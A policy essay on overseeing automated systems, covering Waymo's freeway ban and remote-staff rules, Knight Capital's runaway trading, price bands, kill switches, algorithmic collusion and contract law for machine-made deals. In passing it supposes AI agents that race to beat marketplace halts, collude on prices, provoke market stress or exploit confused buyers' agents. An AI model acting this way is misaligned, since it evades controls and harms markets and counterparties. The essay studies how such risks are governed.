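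Before its driverless cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable.

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. If so, the order may send some passengers into human-driven cars that are more dangerous on average. But construction zones make up a small part of Waymo's driving, so its overall average reveals little about safety there. A car could be much safer than a human on ordinary roads and still be a serious danger to someone repairing a freeway at night. A ban limited to freeways fits that pattern of risk better than a ban on the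 whole service.

### Vehicles that never carry people

Federal standards for protecting car occupants used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which make little sense for a vehicle that has neither. In March 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, rewrote the standards. Driverless vehicles that carry people must still protect them as well as ordinary cars do, but vehicles designed never to carry anyone are exempt from occupant-protection standards.

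This exemption is sensible because a delivery robot has no occupants for an airbag to protect. The exemption depends on whether the vehicle is designed to carry people, so a robotaxi driving empty between two passengers still needs seat belts and airbags for the next one. NHTSA removed only requirements that protect people who could never be in the vehicle, which makes its exemption more careful than OSHA's for remote chemical sites.

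People outside the vehicle need protection whether or not anyone is inside. The 2022 rule left the federal standards for brakes and lights in place, and NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, as it did with Waymo's construction-zone software. The safety of cyclists and road workers also depends heavily on how the software drives, which California regulates mostly through the DMV's permit.

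An empty vehicle also has no passenger to report dangerous driving. Potter mentions an Austin passenger's account of a Waymo veering into oncoming traffic. If the car had been delivering parcels instead, the public might have heard about it only from another driver. Regulators can reasonably exempt delivery vehicles from airbag requirements, but they have more reason to require these vehicles to record and report their own near misses.

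### What a permit gives the authority

A company needs the DMV's permission before it puts a driverless car on a public road. It must first test with a safety driver and then without one, and must prepare a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. For ordinary-sized vehicles, each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles of driving. By the time the public can buy a ride, the DMV knows who is responsible for the car, how to reach them and where the car is supposed to operate.

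The permit lets the DMV exercise jurisdiction without having to find a driver, which is especially useful when the people involved are far away. The DMV accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, so the person advising a car in San Francisco may be in another country. A California police officer would have trouble ticketing that person, but the DMV can still act against the company holding the permit. Proposals to register software agents similarly aim to link them to a known party.

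A permit also lets the authority act before anyone gets hurt, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. In the freeway case, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, without the DMV first having to show that another incursion would kill a worker. The state had no comparable power over OpenAI, which restarted its hacking tests on 7 July without asking anyone's permission.

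The DMV's sanctions used to be too blunt because its 2018 regulations only allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit. According to the committee's paper, the DMV took action against just two companies. Pony.AI lost its permit in 2021 after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The other company was Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

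That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver. A permit therefore also lets an authority punish a company for hiding what happened, even when the authority would struggle to prove who caused the injury.

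The 2026 regulations let the DMV limit a fleet's size, restrict the areas, types of road, weather or hours in which it operates, or require a person in the car. A regulator is more likely to use a power that fits the problem. With only its old powers, the DMV would have had to choose in November between suspending Waymo's whole driverless service and asking the company to leave the freeways voluntarily.

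The system works only if the company needs something the state controls, in this case access to public roads, and only within that state. A regulator may also hesitate to restrict a service that hundreds of thousands of people rely on.

### How many cars per person

Some legislators wanted to put people back in charge more directly. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. An amendment loosened this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 1246*. Cortese argued that each remote worker was responsible for dozens of vehicles and that emergency crews could not wait for remote staff.

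Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, although it was unclear how many were on the road at once. One assistant for every five cars in the fleet would have required 600 people.

The same analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person monitoring automated vehicles performs best with about five and can cope with up to nine for short periods. People who watched only three tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault. The study therefore supports a ratio of one person to five vehicles better than the bill's original ratio. But its subjects monitored vehicles continuously, while a remote assistant mainly helps when a car meets something it cannot handle. An assistant can cover many more cars as long as few need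 help at the same time.

Suppose each of 3,000 driverless cars asks an assistant for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. On average, 25 assistants would be busy, so 70 would usually be enough if the requests were spread out. But if a power cut made 1,500 cars ask at once, most of them would have to wait.

| Cars per assistant | Assistants for 3,000 cars | Minutes to deal with 1,500 simultaneous requests |
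|---|---|---|
| 43 | 70 | 22 |
| 5 | 600 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 |

A fixed ratio would leave most of the staff idle on a normal day but would help a great deal in a blackout. It would also give companies little credit for making cars that need less help. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked legislators to see how the 30-second rule worked before setting ratios, and the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to using rigid requirements instead of performance standards. They had a good point, provided regulators test performance under blackout conditions as well as on an average day.

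The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) shows that legislators had dropped the ratio by a July hearing. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the version that became law on 30 September, which takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to employ enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident, and have enough communications capacity for the largest number of sessions they expect at once. Remote drivers, who steer and brake, will have to be in the United States, but this rule does not cover assistants who only give a car advice.

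The law also sets fines, though not for ordinary traffic violations. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician immediately when required. It can seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These fines do not apply to the duty to employ enough remote staff. The DMV enforces that duty through the company's permit, which it cannot renew or expand unless the company certifies that it complies.

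Companies do not have to meet the immediate-response standard if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off their cars. A long blackout could cause such a failure by disabling mobile phone masts. If a fleetwide failure then threatens to block traffic or emergency crews, the company must tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are and, where appropriate, send technicians to move them.

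## Automated trading and its limits, halts and kill functions

Software in financial markets deals mainly with other software, unlike Waymo's cars, which still share the road mostly with human drivers. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Regulators have had decades to write rules for trading software. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after computer-driven selling contributed to a crash the previous October.

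Market regulators' rules cover firms that trade with algorithms or connect to an exchange, and the halts depend on measurements such as price and order size. Regulators don't use injury as a trigger because a faulty trading program injures nobody, so such a rule would never apply.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent each to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders. In late July 2012, Knight set out to install new code on all eight SMARS servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

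Knight's servers still held Power Peg, an old function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg afterward. The new code then reused the on/off flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

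When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which had no counter and so kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

A fault in Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC fined it $12 million. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and other firms had to rescue it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

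Staff were at work throughout. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". This gave them almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace the large ones. While SMARS kept trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Like OpenAI's responders on 27 June, staff had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty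 system.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they all passed through that account, a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

### Checking orders at the gateway

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Every order must pass through the broker's connection to take effect. Before an order leaves, the broker's controls must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is unreasonable, or if it appears to be a duplicate.

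Suppose a broker sets a customer's limit at $10 million. The customer holds $8 million of shares and has unfilled orders to buy another $1.6 million. A new order for $500,000 would bring the total to $10.1 million, so the software rejects it. If the software ignored the unfilled orders, it would count only $8.5 million and accept the new one. Knight's limits for its trading groups ignored unfilled orders in this way.

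Where a check is placed matters as much as the limit it enforces. Knight Capital had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but not enough on the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it would have exposed the fault.

ESMA now expects firms to make a similar comparison. If a firm splits an order for 1,000 shares into lots of 100, each lot passes a size limit of 500, so that limit would not stop a program that kept sending lots beyond the original order. A check on the running total would stop it after the tenth lot. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let the trader override them, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override alone or avoid by splitting the order.

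The gateway also gives authorities a party to hold responsible. In the EU, a broker that lets clients send orders through its systems must ensure that those clients follow the trading rules. If a client is not an investment firm under EU law, the broker alone is responsible. Buying the software from someone else does not shift responsibility, so a chain of suppliers does not make it unclear who is responsible, unlike in the pumping-station example.

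### Price bands and market-wide halts

A broker's check covers only the orders that pass through that broker. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs sold or stopped buying at the same time. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% from the previous day's close and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Some shares sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide halts then in force required a fall of at least 10%, so none was triggered. Regulators needed a lower threshold for the whole market and a separate one for single shares.

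For individual stocks, US exchanges now use the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan. It prevents trades outside a band around a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band is 5% either way for most of the day.

A share with a reference price of $25 and a 5 per cent limit can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If a faulty program floods the market with sell orders and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if, within that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

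The band moves with the market, so if the price slides gradually and the five-minute average falls to $24, the lower limit becomes $22.80. A share can therefore lose much more than 5% in an afternoon without a pause if it falls slowly. This suits a control meant to catch sudden failures, since a fall in a company's shares may be justified. It also means price bands cannot replace checks at the gateway. The bands were not yet in operation when Knight failed, and the SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks involved.

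The market-wide halts work similarly but measure the S&P 500 index against its previous close. The table assumes the index closed at 6,000.

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute stop, under the same condition |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

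These are all system-state triggers. Nobody has to complain, prove a loss or identify the program that caused the fall before trading stops.

### Whether halts work

The flash crash provides some of the best evidence for halts. At 2:45 pm, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, though it was too short for people to confer.

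The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not go on to fall by 13% on any of them. In 2021 an industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The exchanges run the halts and had a stake in that conclusion, and no one can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

The main objection to trading halts is that a halt can bring on the fall it is meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt soon may sell while it is still possible, which pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing present a model in which prices swing more and trading speeds up as prices near the threshold, and they found supporting evidence in market data.

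In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the scheme after four days of trading. The two thresholds were probably too close together, because traders could see at the first halt that the second was near. They were two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds.

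Halting parts of a connected system separately can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. With some shares paused, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

The case for short halts is strongest when buyers have briefly disappeared or a program has malfunctioned, and weaker when investors have a good reason to sell. AI agents subject to similar halts will probably learn where the threshold is. If a marketplace freezes after a certain number of deals, for example, an agent may rush to complete its own before the freeze.

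### Kill functions and tagged algorithms

The EU regulates in more detail how a trading firm runs its software. Its rules apply when a computer determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, but not when it only chooses where to send the order. ESMA adds that the rules still apply when a trader approves each order. Unlike OSHA's duties at remote chemical sites, the EU rules do not depend on whether a person is involved.

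*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed requirements. A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Before the algorithm starts, the firm must cap the number of instruments it can trade, the value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it can use. Every year, the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

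Another control counts how many times a running algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a preset number, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on, much like a dead man's switch. A trader and an independent risk team must also watch in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event, in which time Knight would have lost about $850,000 at its average rate.

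In case something still goes wrong, the firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every market. It cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one ten minutes after the opening, it would still have owned all the shares it had bought by then. Switching off a large trader can also disturb the market, so firms must plan how to shut down their systems in an orderly way.

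The regulation requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop a faulty algorithm without stopping the others. When EU firms report transactions to regulators, they must also identify the algorithms behind their investment decisions and trades. Authorities can then trace a suspicious trade to a particular algorithm and the firm accountable for it.

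Finally, the firm must assess its own compliance every year. Its risk managers write the report, its internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. Knight's experience is a reason not to rely heavily on these assessments. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls under the American rule and concluded that they were good enough, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed supporting statements, and the chief executive signed a certificate five months before the accident. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 through an earlier mistake with test data, but it fixed only that problem. The SEC (2013) announced that the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

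### AI trading agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A fixed program such as Power Peg could do great damage but could not learn such a strategy.

Regulators have so far mostly applied their existing rules to AI. ESMA acknowledges that the EU's trading rules do not mention AI, but it wants supervisors to check how firms address it in their yearly self-assessments. It suggests that firms should run new tests after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments could add up to a major untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk. According to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by four UK regulators, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has no specific requirements for AI agents, but firms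 that use them in regulated services must still follow its general rules.

Some officials doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. The Knight case partly supports this view, because the firm's staff were watching and their intervention made things worse. But accountability alone would not have stopped the orders any sooner, whereas an automatic limit would have.

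*Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders do not expect agents able to replace them any time soon, partly because an agent might go rogue. The traders have an interest in being right, and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected. Regulators should not wait until traders are replaced to act, since software already decides the price and timing of most orders.

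Gateway limits should carry over to AI better than testing does. An agent may behave differently in a test than in the market, but a limit on order size works even if no one understands why the agent placed the order. However, these limits can miss a harmful strategy made up entirely of orders that look normal.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software also raises this problem in ordinary shops and services. Competition law has long dealt with rivals who secretly agree to keep prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) distinguishes such agreements from tacit collusion, in which companies observe and match each other's moves without communicating. Software may be unusually good at tacit collusion because it reacts quickly.

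Suppose two filling stations each earn £1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns £1,500 a day until the other matches it, and then both earn £700. If the rival takes a week to respond, the price-cutter gains £3,500, which nearly 12 days of lower profits then erase. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is about £21 and disappears in under two hours. A program that experiments with prices can therefore learn that undercutting is unprofitable, even if nobody has told it to cooperate.

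In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found in simulations that pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, before gradually returning to high prices. Later experiments found similar results with agents based on large language models, though DRCF stresses that this evidence comes only from controlled settings. There is less evidence from real markets, and it concerns simpler software. Assad and colleagues found that where two or three German filling stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software.

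Some markets are more at risk of collusion than others. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites research by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents, and more varied ones, made collusion less likely. It also notes that researchers have reached no consensus.

The usual event trigger in this area is an agreement or other understanding between companies, which leaves evidence such as e-mails and witnesses. The CMA offers leniency to companies that confess and up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel. Neither offer helps if two programs have learned to keep prices high and no employee knows. The authority is therefore developing software to screen markets for signs of collusion. It can also open a market investigation, which may let it fix a lack of competition without proving that the companies had an understanding.

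That power comes close to a system-state trigger, but it is much harder to use than a price band. An exchange only has to calculate 5% of $25. An authority deciding whether petrol is too expensive has to estimate what it would cost in a competitive market, because high prices may simply reflect high costs, and companies will dispute the estimate.

Enforcement has so far focused on cases with more familiar evidence. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. The European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, but the EU has not yet issued an infringement decision in this area, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

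### What exchanges have and open networks may lack

Software is unusually easy to control on a stock exchange because every order arrives through a limited number of brokers. An AI agent that buys supplies for a company can make offers by e-mail or on thousands of websites without going through a broker, although payment networks could serve as gateways for some of its purchases.

Shares also have a public price that changes by the second. A one-off contract to clean an office has no reference price, so a 5% band could not be applied to it. Controls on an agent that signs such contracts would have to use other quantities, such as how much it has spent in an hour or how many contracts it has signed.

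Members of an exchange have also agreed to its rules in advance, which is why exchanges could cancel thousands of trades after the flash crash without going to court over each one. If two companies' agents agreed to thousands of absurd contracts over the open internet, no one might have the power to cancel them all at once, and the companies might be in different countries.

Halts need the same kind of cooperation. Fourteen US exchanges and the body that oversees brokers take part in the LULD Plan, so a seller cannot avoid a pause by sending the order to another exchange. On an open network, an agent that one marketplace has stopped could move to another within seconds. Even a marketplace that checks every agent carefully could miss some dangers because, as DRCF points out, interactions across a whole network can cause harm when no single agent looks faulty.

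## Contracts and official decisions that no person made

In 2017 a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cancelled 13 trades between computer programs. Unlike the US exchanges after the flash crash, it had no valid rule that allowed it to do so. The case that followed depended on what a person had known, although nobody had been watching when the programs traded.

Many legal protections depend on somebody's state of mind. A buyer can sometimes escape a mistaken contract if the seller knew about the mistake, and a taxpayer can rely on a decision once an official has actually made it. When programs act alone, a court has to find a person who knew about the mistake or made the decision, change the test, or leave the losing side without the protection.

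### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal set out the following facts in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out.

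On 19 April the platform calculated from the few remaining offers that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had too few market prices to work from and had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

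The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin, far more than their accounts held. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to defend the reversal under general contract law, and it relied mainly on the doctrine of mistake.

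### What the other side knew

Suppose a shop means to sell a laptop for $2,000 but types $20, and a customer who has spotted the error orders a hundred. Lawyers call this a unilateral mistake, because only one side is mistaken. Under Singapore law, the contract is void if the customer actually knew that the shop was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price. A customer who deliberately ignored an obvious mistake is treated as having known about it. If the customer did not know but should have, a court may set the contract aside only if the customer also behaved unconscionably.

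A mistake about the background to a deal is usually not enough to escape it. The leading English case, from 1871, concerned a racehorse trainer who thought he was buying old oats and got new ones. A seller can hold the buyer to the deal if he merely realises that the buyer has misjudged the oats, but not if he realises that the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats.

In the Singapore case, nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges ruled against Quoine. They held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contracts, because both sides' programs had set the prices exactly as designed. The customers' mistake was to assume that Quoine's platform would work properly.

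The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had been the right kind. The trial judge had looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The majority started there too, but also counted anything he learned before the contract was made. Otherwise, the court would have to ignore the knowledge of someone who later discovered an error and left the program running to profit from it. The question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and was trying to take advantage of that.

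Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software, passed this test. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew the platform might run out of orders, but he had not seen a real possibility that anyone would trade at 10 bitcoin. Quoine was therefore liable for breaking its contract with B2C2, although B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it.

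The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had in effect answered that question when he e-mailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because the error was fundamental and obvious, and because reversing them would not have harmed B2C2 or any third party.

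The majority called this kind of test artificial. It reasoned that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results, so a court should not give them one afterwards. This is a good argument on an exchange, where traders need to know that a completed trade will stand and the operator can write a proper cancellation rule. Mance replied that parties could also have provided for most of the situations that the law of mistake covers, yet courts still grant relief when they have not.

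The majority's test also discourages traders from monitoring their programs. Once the programmer has finished, only what people actually learn counts against them. A trader who sleeps through an absurd sale can keep the money, but one who checks the program at 3 am and sees the sale has to do something about it.

### A program that nobody told what to do

The majority's reasoning relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a choice Boonen made. The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the harder case of non-deterministic systems that run with no human in the loop. A working paper from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, notes that it may be difficult to explain what such a system did or to trace its actions to the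 will of a particular party.

A wholesaler's AI sales agent might learn from thousands of deals that some buyers' agents will accept any price when they lose their source of market data. One night, it could sell cooking oil to a restaurant chain's agent at $500 a bottle instead of $2, using a strategy that nobody at the wholesaler wrote or knew about.

A court applying the majority's test would start with the programmer, who might work for an AI company and have no idea that the wholesaler exists. That programmer would not have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept $500, so the contract would probably stand. The majority also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which could mean the wholesaler's sales manager. A manager who had seen similar sales the week before and left the agent running would be in a weaker position than one who had never opened the records.

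A court could try to close this gap by treating the agent's records as the wholesaler's own knowledge. If the agent had recorded that the buyer's price data seemed to be missing, the wholesaler could hardly call $500 an honest bargain. But this would reward companies for using agents that keep poor records. The trial judge in the Singapore case expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but did not suggest how.

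Mance's test works the same way for a learning agent as for a fixed program, because it does not depend on how the program arrived at the price. Any reasonable trader who heard about the $500 bottle would conclude that something had gone wrong. The test is much less certain at $2.60, a price that could reflect a shortage, a poor negotiator or a fault. It also offers little help once the goods have been resold, which software can do within seconds. Mance would not have undone the trades if doing so harmed an innocent third party who had since bought the bitcoin.

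His approach therefore suits learning agents better, but mainly for gross errors that someone discovers quickly. A price band like those on US stock exchanges would have blocked both the bitcoin trades and the sale of oil, without a court having to examine what anyone knew.

### Electronic agents in American law

US law has long recognized that programs can make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The restaurant chain in the example could not avoid a contract on the grounds that all its staff were off duty when it was made.

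The Singapore court reached a similar result from older principles. It cited an English car park case in which the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having the machine ready, and the customer accepts by putting in money. The owner does not need to know that the customer exists.

Section 10 of the American act gives individuals a special right to undo some errors. Suppose a chef orders oil on a supplier's website and types 1,000 bottles instead of 100. If the site gave the chef no chance to prevent or correct the error, the chef can undo the order. The chef must tell the supplier promptly, take reasonable steps to return the oil, and not have used it or benefited from it. The supplier cannot remove this right in its terms. The rule makes sense because a human sales clerk might have queried the order, while a program would have shipped it. It also encourages suppliers to add a confirmation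 page.

| Who makes the error | Who receives the order | Special right to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A chef | The supplier's program | Yes, if the conditions are met |
| The restaurant's program | The supplier's program | No |
| The restaurant's program | A sales clerk | No |

A restaurant that orders through a program has no such right, even though the supplier's program is just as unlikely to query the order. Businesses can partly fill this gap by agreeing on a procedure to detect errors in their messages. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the act leaves the matter to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

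A contract between two machines therefore raises the problem in Quoine again, but American courts have more room to grant relief. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, allows relief for a mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of it. It also allows relief if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, even if the other side had no reason to know of the mistake. The restaurant chain could make a strong argument about its $500 oil, but it would still have to identify a mistaken belief that somebody held, such as a manager's belief that the agent would pay market prices. The wholesaler would answer that a company takes this risk when it gives an agent a bank account and no price limit.

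### The UN's model law

International trade raises the same questions, and the two companies may also be under different laws. In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a model law on automated contracts, which covers AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024).

Article 7 of the model law sets out who is responsible for what a program does. The parties to a contract follow whatever procedure they have agreed on for deciding this. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and UNCITRAL added that an unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. The wholesaler would therefore have to accept its agent's deals as its own, even if it had bought the agent from an AI company. The restaurant chain could hold the wholesaler responsible without having to find the programmer, though Article 7 applies only between the parties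 to the contract.

Broadly, Article 8 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* prevents one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it does not depend on why a programmer chose a particular price. But it can still depend on what one party should have known, and a court would have to decide whether that means what the wholesaler's staff should have known while they were asleep or what they would have known if they had seen the sale.

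The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the model law in December 2024, but the model law takes effect in a country only if the legislature enacts it. More than a hundred jurisdictions have laws based on UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, so its models can spread widely, but that count does not include adoptions of the new model law. Companies can also write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

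### A tax letter that was not a decision

The rules on automated contracts bind a company to the contracts its program makes. An Australian court was more lenient with the government when a computer produced a letter that an official had not meant to send.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone, then typed some details into a template. The computer system produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it went out.

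According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. But the officer had meant only to give him time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90.

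Pintarich argued that the office had made its decision in the letter and could not later make a different one. Two of the three appeal judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. They still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than $75,000.

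The letter had asked Pintarich for about $17,000 in interest. After the ruling he still owed the rest, less a partial waiver in 2016 that the dissenting judge described as very minor. He also had to pay the tax office's legal costs for the appeal. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at the trial. A taxpayer who raises them at trial might do better.

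### Looking at the letter instead of the officer

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, would have asked whether the letter came from the office's normal work and whether an outsider would take it for a decision. The officer had the authority to waive the interest and was responsible for dealing with the request. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without reading. He thought that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human thought.

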